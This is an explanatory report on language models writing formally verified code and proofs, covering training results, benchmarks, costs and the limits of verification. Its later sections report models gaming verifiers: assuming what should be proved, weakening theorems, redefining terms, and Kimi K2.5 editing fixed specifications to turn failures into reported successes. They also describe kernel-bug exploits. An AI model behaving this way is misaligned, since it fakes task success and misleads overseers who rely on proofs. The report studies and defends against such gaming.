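Partial credit wasn't enough for weaker models. On the same SWE-Proof task, the Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4%. They did improve on DafnyBench, where the tasks are easier:

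| Starting model | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.5 → 22.6% | 13.9 → 27.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 → 51.6% | 43.4 → 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 → 53.2% | 43.4 → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 → 51.6% | 41.8 → 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.4 → 76.7% | 66.1 → 93.5% |

Even without this training, the 35B model beat every smaller model that had it. It is also from a newer generation of Qwen, so size may not be the only reason. Either way, choosing a better general model helped more than training a weaker one on proofs.

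The trained 35B model was competitive with leading general models at code generation but not at annotation repair. On DafnyBench code generation, it scored 93.5%, compared with 92.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 under the same protocol. On annotation repair, it verified 76.7%, while the two Claude models verified 90.7% and 95.4%.

The gains from specialized training may be somewhat overstated. Ma and colleagues report the version of each model that did best on the held-out programs, and the code generation test has only 124 such programs. They also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning because it used up space that the program needed. The untrained model might have scored higher with reasoning and more space.

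Training taught Ma and colleagues' model to recover from failure, which the model in the thesis hardly learned. In SWE-Proof code generation, the share of failed first submissions that Ma and colleagues' model eventually turned into verified programs rose from 28% early in training to 89% late. The difference between the two models could be because Ma and colleagues' model had up to 20 turns and could see the whole conversation, while the thesis allowed four attempts and showed its model only the latest failure.

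### The frozen proof specialist

The 93.5% on code generation comes from two models working together. Ma and colleagues first trained a proof specialist to repair annotations, then froze its weights. While they trained a second model on code generation, the specialist rewrote only the annotations in each of that model's submissions. The verifier and audit checked both versions and the better score counted, so a bad rewrite could not lower the score.

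Without the specialist, the second model verified 88.7% on DafnyBench instead of 93.5%, and 87.5% on SWE-Proof instead of 100%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from training the second model itself. In 165 of 1,589 held-out DafnyBench runs, the second model's own version failed and the specialist's version verified. The specialist had to be fairly capable to help, and a 1.7B specialist made no difference.

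### Verus programs and ordinary issues

The trained model also improved on Verus, although this training included neither Rust nor Verus. On tasks based on HumanEval, its success rate at code generation rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. On annotation repair, it rose from 9.5% to 13.1%, which could be chance. Some of what the model learned from Dafny therefore carried over, but it still struggled with Verus. In Verus code generation, 70% of its turns contained no action the harness could execute, up from 51% before training. The same model reached 92.4% on the Dafny version of HumanEval.

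Ma and colleagues then asked the model to resolve real issues in Python projects. It had to change the project's code and also write and prove a Nagini program that captured the required behavior. An issue counted as resolved if the changed code passed the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. Over training, the number of issues the model resolved, out of 109 held-out issues, rose from 65 (59.6%) to 79 (72.5%).

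This doesn't show that learning to write proofs made the model better at ordinary coding, because the training also rewarded it directly for passing the projects' tests, and Ma and colleagues didn't train a version on tests alone. The specialist's contribution is also uncertain. Without the specialist, the success rate started at 62.4% and peaked at 68.8%, with no clear upward trend. The peaks with and without the specialist are four issues apart, and each measurement has a standard error of about four percentage points.

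### Learning to split a proof into lemmas

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to split a Lean theorem into lemmas and then prove them. The resulting model, Goedel-Code-Prover-8B, receives a finished program and specification and writes only the proof.

A good set of lemmas must be enough to prove the theorem, and each lemma should be true and easier to prove than the theorem. Lean checks that the lemmas are sufficient. A separate tool tests each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs, and one counterexample is enough to reject the whole set. Without this test, the model could pass Lean's check by proposing a contradiction as a lemma, since a contradiction implies any theorem.

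To estimate difficulty, Li and colleagues count the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for every" or a function on lists. If the theorem G has d(G) operators and its lemmas have d₁ to dₖ, the decomposition score S is

```
D = T × log(e^(d₁/T) + … + e^(dₖ/T))
S = max(1 − D / d(G), 0)
```

S is 0 if the lemmas fail either check. D is close to the operator count of the longest lemma, and T controls how much the other lemmas add.

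One example program finds the only number that appears once in a list where every other number appears twice. The theorem has 18 operators, and two proposed lemmas have 7 and 8. With T set to 1, D is about 8.3 and the score S is about 0.54. A single lemma that restated the theorem would score 0. Because S varies continuously, it can distinguish a good split from a mediocre one during training. The system also uses S to rank splits when it searches for a proof.

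General models wrote most of the training material. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced 281,000 examples of splitting theorems and 151,000 of proving lemmas. After fine-tuning their model on these examples, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve splitting, with S as the reward. For proving lemmas, the reward would have been only pass or fail, so they continued fine-tuning on successful proofs instead.

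Goedel-Code-Prover-8B proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, with 68.8% on Verina, 54.0% on CLEVER and 62.3% on AlgoVeri. BFS-Prover-V2-32B, a specialized prover, was the best of nine other models at 23.8%. But the other models had much less compute. Most made 128 separate proof attempts for each theorem, without feedback. Goedel-Code-Prover could split a theorem into up to 32 lemmas, revise each lemma's proof up to 128 times using Lean's error messages, and repeat the whole process in 32 separate runs. With a single run, it proved only 29.1% of Verina.

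Li and colleagues also compare Goedel-Code-Prover's 62.3% on AlgoVeri in Lean with Gemini 3 Flash's 40.3% in Dafny. Gemini had to write both the programs and the proofs, whereas Goedel-Code-Prover verified programs that GPT-5.2 had already written.

Their tests on Verina help separate the effect of training from that of the harness:

| Model that splits the theorem | Model that writes the proofs | Proved |
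|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 68.8% |

Splitting the theorem raised the score by about 35 points with general models alone, and using the trained model for both jobs added another 14. The harness also raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 20.1% to 44.9% without further training. Reinforcement learning added 1 to 3 points beyond fine-tuning. The 8B model still beat the pair of general models in this harness, even though one of them had helped write its training data.

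Goedel-Code-Prover resolved 153 of the 189 Verina tasks, 23 of them by finding a counterexample, whereas EasyProver later resolved all 189 with a general model. A team can run an 8B model on its own hardware, which might make specialized training worthwhile even if a general model scores higher. But Li and colleagues didn't measure the cost of each proof, so it isn't clear that the smaller model is cheaper once it has made 32 runs.

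## Whether verified coding can advance apart from general coding

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the strategy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Verified coding looks protective because a proof can rule out bugs that attackers would otherwise exploit, but general coding ability helps attackers as well as defenders. Money spent on a specialized prover would achieve little if the next general model could do the same proofs, and it could help attackers if training on proofs made models better at coding in general.

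### Reasons to expect the two to advance together

Specialized models depend on general ones. The training studies in the previous section all began with a Qwen model, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote most of the training examples for Goedel-Code-Prover. A better general model gives the next specialized model a better starting point and better training examples.

General models also catch up. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary coding agents from three companies on the Lean benchmarks that Li and colleagues had used for Goedel-Code-Prover, with a budget of up to $30 per problem.

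| System | CLEVER | Verina | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B, proved | 54.0% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B, proved or refuted | 60.2% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra | 91.9% | 87.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek Harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.9% | 58.2% | 79.2% |

The second row is fairer to Goedel-Code-Prover, which found counterexamples to 47 of its 427 tasks, so no prover could have proved them. The two groups also used different implementations of CLEVER and AlgoVeri, so small differences mean little. The general agents are far ahead on CLEVER, two of them are slightly ahead on Verina, and none is ahead on AlgoVeri. Goedel-Code-Prover, an 8B specialist with a large search budget, did better against newer general models than the headline figures suggest.

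*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests general models on mathematical proofs, using a simple loop in which they edit a Lean file, read the errors, search the library, and keep going after a failed submission. With Claude Opus 4.7, h1 proved 9 of 23 graduate-level theorems, while MerLean, a system that prescribes how to plan and divide a proof, proved 10 with the same model. Replacing Opus 4.7 with its successor, Opus 4.8, raised h1's total to 13. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, solved 43 of 100 hard algebra problems in h1, while the published score for Leanstral 1.5, a specialized prover, was 34.

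Even small models can improve abruptly between generations. Serbanuta and colleagues tried nine general models on ten of their VeriContest theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved nothing in 43 attempts, while Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 48 of 50. Anthropic may have trained the newer model on proofs, so this isn't evidence that ordinary coding skill caused the improvement. But anyone who had funded a small specialized prover to fill that gap would have found that a general model could now prove these theorems.

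Specialist models may also fail on unfamiliar material. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) reports that they did especially poorly on miniCTX, a benchmark whose theorems rely on definitions from the surrounding project. Proofs about programs also rely on such definitions, since each program has its own.

### The case for separate progress

Training with verifier rewards can produce large gains without any change in the underlying general model. Ma and colleagues used it to bring a 35B Qwen model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at code generation on DafnyBench. Across the five models, the gains did not consistently shrink as the starting model improved. The strongest model gained the least on annotation repair (9 points) but the most on code generation (27 points), which suggests that the training does more than make up for a weak starting model.

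A specialist model doesn't always need a stronger model to write its training data. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a model invents new Verus problems, tries to solve them, and learns from the solutions that Verus accepts. On Dafny2Verus, the benchmark that supplied its starting problems, it solved 65.6% on the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for a simpler form of training and 24.1% for AlphaVerus, an earlier system. It also did better than both on exercises from two other benchmarks, but solved only 25% and 16% of them. This kind of self-play can replace some of the data from stronger models, but it still requires an initial model and starting problems.

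Small models also widen access, because a team can run them on its own hardware and keep its code private. Open-weight general models offer the same privacy, so this favors specialization only where the hardware can't run a larger model.

On this evidence, a specialist model can get ahead of current general models, but probably not for long. A lead of a few months could still be useful if people use the specialist model in that time to verify important software.

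### What a proof costs

Even if general models can do every proof, specialized systems might do them more cheaply. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a harness for writing Rocq proofs. The harness changes the information a general model receives when a proof fails, without training a model.

Rocq's ordinary error message names the failing step but omits the goals and hypotheses at that point. RAIN inserts a query just before the step, runs Rocq again and passes the missing information to the model. Rocq also stops at the first error, so a mistake in one case of a proof can hide mistakes in later cases. RAIN temporarily tells Rocq to accept the broken case, collects up to two more errors, and returns them together. The final proof must pass with no cases exempted.

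Zhou and colleagues ran each system ten times on 100 theorems from open-source Rocq projects. The costs below are averages per attempt on theorems that both systems in the pair solved at least once.

| Model | System | Attempts that succeeded | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | RAIN | 36.7% | 2.43 million tokens |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | Claude Code | 24.2% | 5.06 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | RAIN | 89.8% | $0.014 |
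| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 85.7% | $0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | RAIN | 92.7% | $0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 94.7% | $0.62 |

With DeepSeek, RAIN cost 49% less than Claude Code, and with GPT-5.4 it cost 17% less than Codex. Its advantage in success rate shrank as the model got stronger and became a small deficit with GPT-5.4. The model affected cost much more than the harness did. Inside RAIN, GPT-5.4 cost about 36 times as much as DeepSeek, and its success rate was only 3 percentage points higher. Of the 100 theorems, 95 have human proofs of at most 50 steps, so DeepSeek might fall further behind on theorems that need longer proofs.

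It makes sense to try cheap models first when they can prove most of the theorems. Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the verifier they were testing, used this approach to prove all 1,325 VeriContest theorems a second time. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in their study, attempted every theorem and proved 1,146. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 for Opus alone, but the true saving is somewhat smaller because 348 of Luna's 2,198 sessions have no usage record. The median proof also took 32 minutes instead of 3, although some of that time was lost to interruptions.

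*A benchmark for vericoding* suggested building a router to predict which model should attempt each problem. Serbanuta and colleagues didn't need a prediction, because Lean shows when the cheap model has failed. Paying for the failed attempts meant that the theorems Opus then proved cost about 9% more than if Opus had started on them.

A single inexpensive model might make even this arrangement unnecessary. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten theorems in the smaller test for about $0.40 each, less than the $0.48 average of the two-model run, though few of them were hard. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol matched or beat the company's more expensive Astra at every effort level tested on proofs in TLA+, a language for specifying concurrent systems. At high effort, Astra cost about 3.6 times as much as Sol.

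Projects that have to write definitions and theorems as well as proofs differ in where they use expensive models. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model directs cheap models that search for proofs. The cheap models' costs per solved lemma varied more than tenfold at similar accuracy. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), expensive models write the proofs and cheaper ones do the exploratory work, because a bad attempt can be hard to detect and can affect later tasks. Cheap models are safest where the statement is already fixed and the checker catches every failure.

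Savings are also possible with one model. Yao and colleagues' CoCo-Prover decides for each goal whether to use Lean's automation, write a proof directly, propose a shared lemma or abandon a failing approach. It also decides how much reasoning to use. With GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it cost between 1% and 31% less than Humanize, the strongest rival, on function-level problems that both solved. In a test on 30 problems, replacing the routing with a fixed order raised the cost by 40%.

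These savings came from better harnesses and cheaper general models. Training on proofs could lower costs too, but Li and colleagues had no comparable cost figures for Goedel-Code-Prover.

Access still depends heavily on price. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that one 13-hour run of a project to formalize numerical mathematics cost about $1,300, or roughly $70,000 for a month at that rate. In a first trial on the opening of a textbook, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost $4.24 and GPT-6.1 Sol cost an estimated $26.68. The trial doesn't show that the two models' output was equally good.

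### Spillover between proofs and ordinary coding

Skill at ordinary programming seems to carry over to proofs. Codex and Claude Code are general coding tools, yet they did nearly as well as RAIN on Rocq proofs when they ran strong models.

There is little evidence on how training for verified coding affects general coding. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) describes a model trained on Rust code, on debugging Verus proofs and on translating C into Rust. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real issues in Python projects, fell from 72.4% to 70.5%. The paper attributes the drop entirely to the training, but it could be chance, since 1.9 points is about one standard error of a single score on a 500-problem test. Even if the drop is real, the Verus proofs may not have caused it, because they were only one part of the training data.

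In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) trained models to insert assertions that a computer can check while a program runs. For example, a program that merges overlapping intervals should first sort them by starting point, and an assertion that checks this order would expose a version that sorts by end point. The training used only assertions that held in correct programs and failed in faulty ones. The models also improved at judging whether programs were correct and at repairing them. Training on proofs might have the same benefit, since loop invariants require similar reasoning about a program's intermediate states, but the assertions in this study came with no proofs.

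Ma and colleagues' model got better at resolving Python issues while it learned to verify programs, but its training also rewarded passing the projects' tests. Writing a proof during the task doesn't seem to help by itself. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents that had to write a specification and verify code against it resolved at most 85.6% of issues, compared with 85.0% for agents that just fixed the code.

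There is little sign that work on proofs would greatly accelerate general coding, or that anyone has studied the question carefully. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, doesn't report what the theorem-proving data contributed.

### What people can improve without training a model

Verifiers, proof libraries, translators, specifications, benchmarks and proof-checking services can advance independently of any model, and a stronger model can use them as soon as it is released.

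Changing only the interface to the verifier can greatly affect how many problems a model solves. Moalla and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 competition problems in two simple loops, h1 and AxProverBase, with a limit of $20 per problem. The model solved 69 problems in h1 and 18 in AxProverBase. h1 compiles the file after every edit, while AxProverBase has the model rewrite the whole proof each round. Of AxProverBase's failed compilations, 42% stopped at an invalid library import, an error h1 avoids by importing all of Lean's mathematical library in advance. Removing h1's search and inspection tools reduced its score from 69 to 49.

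Translators make it possible to verify existing code in a proof assistant. Serbanuta and colleagues used modified versions of Charon and Aeneas, which together translate Rust into Lean. A Rust function that changes data through a mutable reference becomes a Lean function that takes the old value and returns the new one. Rust's ownership rules make this sound. Loops become recursive functions. They translated all 1,007 VeriContest programs, but 27 problems needed changes to the code or specification first. One program used floating-point numbers, which the translation couldn't model, and two used hash tables, which would have added unproved axioms. Removing these limits is ordinary engineering work.

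Better specifications may help more than better proofs on some tasks. When the agents in *SWE-Proof* received a correct specification instead of writing their own, they resolved 96.2% of issues with Nagini, up from 85.0% for agents without one. Some of that gain comes from the information in the specification, which describes what the fix should do and which someone still has to supply.

Tools can also find faults in specifications. Xie and colleagues built a program that turns Verus postconditions into runnable checks and tries them on deliberately wrong outputs. It found 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest, including one that accepted −9 and −8 as positions in an array. A shared service could check proofs with Lean Comparator, which EasyProver and the system in *Numina Fuse* use as an independent check.

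Once these tools are public, an AI company can also use them to train general models, with verifiers providing the reward and benchmarks providing training material. This is a problem for differential development only if the resulting proof skill also improves general coding.

### An experiment that would separate them

The most direct experiment would compare three groups of copies of one base model. The first would be trained on verified programs with a reward from the verifier, and the second would be trained with the same amount of compute on ordinary programming problems, with a reward for passing tests. The third would get no further training. All the copies would then be evaluated on the same verified and ordinary coding problems, with the same harness and budget.

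Verified coding could advance separately from general coding if proof training improved only verified coding. If ordinary training improved proofs just as much as proof training did, specialization would add little. If proof training improved ordinary coding as much as ordinary training did, speeding up one would speed up the other. Repeating the comparison on a stronger base model would show whether the specialist's advantage lasts. Ma and colleagues used a fixed base model and matched rewards but didn't test ordinary coding separately. The C-to-Rust study tested ordinary coding but combined proof training with other training.

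A simpler approach would be to correlate general coding scores with verification scores across existing models, but nobody appears to have published such a correlation. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* comes close, but it uses cost, which is a poor proxy for coding ability. On miniCTX, cost explained 11% of the variation in accuracy under one testing method and 23% under the other. When the specialized models were left out, those figures rose to 60% and 55%.

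VeriContest has more suitable data because it tested ten models on both code and proofs for the same problems. But the best model had nearly solved the coding task, while all ten scored below 14% on proofs, which leaves little variation to correlate. A harder coding test and newer models would give a more informative comparison. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that coding skill causes proof skill, since companies may be training each new model on both.

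## What a passed check leaves unproved

A program that passes verification in Dafny, Verus or Lean can still be wrong. The specification may leave out a requirement, the file may not actually prove that the program meets the specification, or the checking software may have a bug. Researchers have documented all three problems, and faulty specifications are the most common.

### Weak specifications

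If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, Dafny accepts this program:

```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies a postcondition that only requires the output to be sorted, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Adding `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)` requires the output `r` to contain the same elements as the input `s`, each the same number of times, and Dafny then rejects the program.

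Experts make similar omissions in large systems. IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, executed each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) recount in *DafnyCert* that researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still verified. Another group found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass.

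Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. One of their examples is a program that should return the smallest number of rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The benchmark it came from had labeled its specification strong, but the only postcondition is that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore also verifies, even though the original program returns 462 when the existing rung is at height 463 and the longest allowed step is 1.

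A check of 3,910 methods from two Dafny benchmarks showed that 16% of the existing labels were wrong. In the single-method files of VeriEquivBench, the larger benchmark, 70% of the specifications labeled strong were actually weak.

A specification that is weak in this sense can still be correct. For example, a search may be allowed to return any position of the key, so its specification accepts several outputs on purpose. A strong specification may allow only one output, but it is wrong if that output is incorrect.

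### The CLEVER audit

CLEVER has 161 short programming problems, each with a human-written reference specification in Lean. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters gave the problems to three general agents. Each agent wrote its own specification from the plain-language description and then tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If it concluded that no proof was possible, it had to support that with an argument or a counterexample.

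The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 entries. The researchers sent every finding to the benchmark's developers, who accepted them all and are correcting it.

In 48 of the 80 problems, the error came from how the specification was encoded in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was to confuse "P and Q" with "if P then Q". For example, suppose a function should return a list of length n whenever n is positive. Writing "n is positive and the list has length n" makes the specification impossible to satisfy when n is 0. Missing parentheses changed the meaning of another 12. Most of the other errors were in the content, and 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the description.

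Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. Claude Code, for instance, wrote programs and proved that they met 34 of the 81. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 cases where the error had made the specification weaker, but in only 21 of the other 64. Comparing two separately written specifications exposed more errors than trying to prove a program against one.

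The agents' scores depend heavily on which specification counts:

| Agent | Proved against its own valid specification (157 entries) | Met CLEVER's original criterion (161 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 55 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 90.4% | 56 |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 75.2% | 35 |
| Best result in the original evaluation | not measured | 1 |

The first column leaves out four entries that no agent could reasonably solve, one of which effectively requires proving the Collatz conjecture. An entry counts if the agent's specification was a defensible reading of the description and the agent proved a program against it in at least one of two runs. The agents themselves judged whether the specifications were defensible, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude Code's judgments.

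The second column also requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to the reference, so it is the one to compare with the original 1 out of 161, though that result came from older models with a ten-minute limit. Claude Code reached 59 when it could propose several specifications per problem. On the 78 entries with sound references, the agents proved programs correct against the reference in 68% to 92% of cases, so most of the apparent difficulty came from the benchmark.

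CLEVER's equivalence test also has a loophole. Two specifications count as equivalent if the same programs satisfy both, so any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. Claude Code produced two proofs that relied on this loophole.

### Errors in Verina

Verina's errors were found when a prover tried to prove its theorems. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that the company's prover, Aristotle, proved 160 of the 189 theorems and refuted 23, or 12%.

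One refuted theorem concerns a program that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. The program's postcondition requires numbers with equal counts to appear in the order they first occur. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so 4 must come first, but the program's output doesn't meet this requirement. Harmonic blames the postcondition, since the order of tied numbers wasn't part of the intended task.

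A refutation proves that the program and the specification disagree, but not which one is wrong. Provers exposed six faulty entries in the version of Verina that Sosso and colleagues tested. Two had wrong specifications, two had bugs in the program, and two lacked a precondition.

### Specifications that models write

Models make different mistakes from people. In the CLEVER audit, Claude's specifications rarely had encoding errors but sometimes left out a constraint. Guidelines for writing specifications reduced the number that Claude itself judged faulty from 10 to 2 per run.

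Verus specifications are harder for most models. *Verus-SpecGym* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct ones for 77.8% of tasks, other frontier models for 51% to 58%, and open-source models for 21% to 26%. The faulty specifications omitted assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. The models could already write correct code for these tasks.

A specification can also change the meaning of a claim without causing an error. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The models received the false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). One model translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the theorem can be proved from an impossible assumption. Similarly, if the preconditions in a program specification contradict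 each other, every program satisfies it.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* measures how much of a human-approved specification agents recover when they translate Python programs into Lean. The files Codex with GPT-5.4 produced always compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10% of the specification. A language model estimated the coverage, so the figure is uncertain.

### Passing the check without proving the claim

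Even when the specification is good, a model can get a file accepted by assuming what it should prove, weakening the theorem, or redefining a term that the theorem uses. Measured rates of such cheating vary widely. It occurred in one of Yu and Martins' 292 programs, but in as many as 45% of submissions early in Ma and colleagues' training, before penalties reduced the rate.

In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited text it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem or rewrote the fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then changed the harness to restore the original text and tell the model what it had done wrong. They don't report how often this happened.

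A high pass rate can also mean little when nobody has cheated. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published system that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. When the system used Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of its samples on HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs terminated and stayed within their arrays, but not that they returned the right answer.

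The system's prompt caused this by showing the model an example with no postcondition and with the expected outputs written as runtime tests, which Dafny assumes will pass during verification. Most of the programs were correct, since 92.6% of all samples passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the verification added little evidence of their correctness.

Vempaty and colleagues propose an automatic check for this problem. It requires at least one postcondition to use a function or predicate from a separate specification file. Only 1.9% of the accepted HumanEval samples passed. This makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the check also rejects useful postconditions written directly in the program. But the check also accepts a predicate that is always true.

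VCG applies this check to every component and produces Rust programs. Even so, 11.5% of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but some failures could come from the translation into Rust or from the tests.

VCG's correct programs often had poor specifications. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) also had preconditions and postconditions that passed separate checks.

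### Frozen specifications and independent rechecking

To stop models from cheating, harnesses freeze the specification and audit each submission for forbidden assumptions. For the audit, Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems in its proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking this list because the editor's check marks appear even if the proof relies on another theorem whose proof is unfinished. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation. The manual recommends Lean Comparator for proofs that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

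Comparator needs two files. The challenge file contains the theorem's statement, written by someone trusted, and the solution file contains the same statement with the model's proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package registry, the program works as follows:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, so that code in the solution can't tamper with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the results to a plain format.
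3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement uses, is identical in both files.
4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again and, if requested, through a second kernel called nanoda.

Comparing the definitions matters because a solution could keep the theorem's wording and redefine "sorted" so that every list is sorted.

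Comparator is less conclusive when the model also writes the program. The challenge must then leave a definition blank for the model to fill in, and many such challenges can be gamed, according to Reservoir. Suppose the task is to decide whether a conjecture is true, and the expected answer is "true" or "false". The model could give the conjecture itself as the answer and trivially prove the two equivalent. Similarly, a model can write a program that calls a helper function from the specification, as one did during the training described earlier. A person or another verifier must therefore always review definitions the solver supplies, according to Reservoir.

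Dafny has no exact counterpart to Comparator, but Silva and colleagues built a similar validator for their own results. It checks that the method and its specification are unchanged, rejects unsound constructs and reruns Dafny.

### The trusted base

Even an honest proof of the right specification depends on the trusted base, which differs between the three languages:

| Task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
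|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the program into logic | Dafny and Boogie | Verus | Lean's front end, plus a translator if the code is in another language |
| Checking the proof | Z3 | Z3 | Lean's kernel |
| Running the program | Dafny's compiler and the target language | Rust's compiler | Lean's compiler and runtime |

All three also depend on the operating system and the hardware.

SMT solvers can have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. Dafny and Verus use Z3 rather than cvc5, so this bug doesn't affect them, but a similar one in Z3 could.

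Compilers can introduce errors after verification. Researchers have tested Dafny's verifier and compiler by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes bugs in code generation as especially dangerous. If the compiler silently produces wrong code, neither the proof nor a review of the source will expose the error.

A translation into logic can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe an attempt to have Claude write a formal model of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially returned the published specification of the algorithm Etcd is based on, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such translations scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

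Tolmach and Klaus prefer translators that follow fixed rules, because correcting one rule fixes every program it affects. When a model does the translation, someone has to find and correct each error separately.

### Bugs in Lean's kernel

Lean's kernel is much smaller than an SMT solver, but in the summer of 2026 people and models found several bugs in it that could each be used to prove a false statement.

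Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attack had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so Comparator already protected against it.

Comparator didn't protect against the next bug, which Lean's developers fixed six days later. According to the notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Lean's kernel failed to check part of certain nested data types. The nanoda kernel didn't have this bug but had another, and the person who found the Lean bug showed that a single proof could exploit both.

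OpenAI's internal models found another bug, described in the notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. To save time, it grouped expressions it had found equal, so if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal. However, the kernel's equality test is incomplete and can fail to confirm that a equals c when it compares them directly. The result therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made, and a carefully constructed proof could use this to derive a contradiction. An OpenAI agent wrote two such proofs, and the nanoda kernel rejected both.

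A second kernel can accept the same false proof as the first. The same release fixed a bug in how the kernel recognizes propositions, and nanoda had also accepted the false proof that exploited it. Lean's developers believe that a third kernel, lean4lean, didn't have the bug. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and a public site where anyone can submit another, so that disagreements between them can expose errors.

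An ordinary proof is unlikely to trigger these kernel bugs, since the known attacks needed specially constructed input. The bugs matter more for models trained with a verifier reward, because the training would reward an exploit as much as a real proof. Still, a benchmark in which half the specifications were wrong is a much bigger problem than a handful of kernel bugs.

### Compiled code and the Lean runtime

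Some Lean proofs save time by running compiled code and trusting the result. These proofs then depend on the compiler being correct, just as the program does. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a contradiction between Lean's logical definition of a function and its compiled version to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The function extracts part of a string. Given an extremely large starting position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

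The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers have fixed the mismatch. Harmonic's counterexample for Verina relied on compiled code in the same way, which doesn't make it wrong but means that more software has to be correct.

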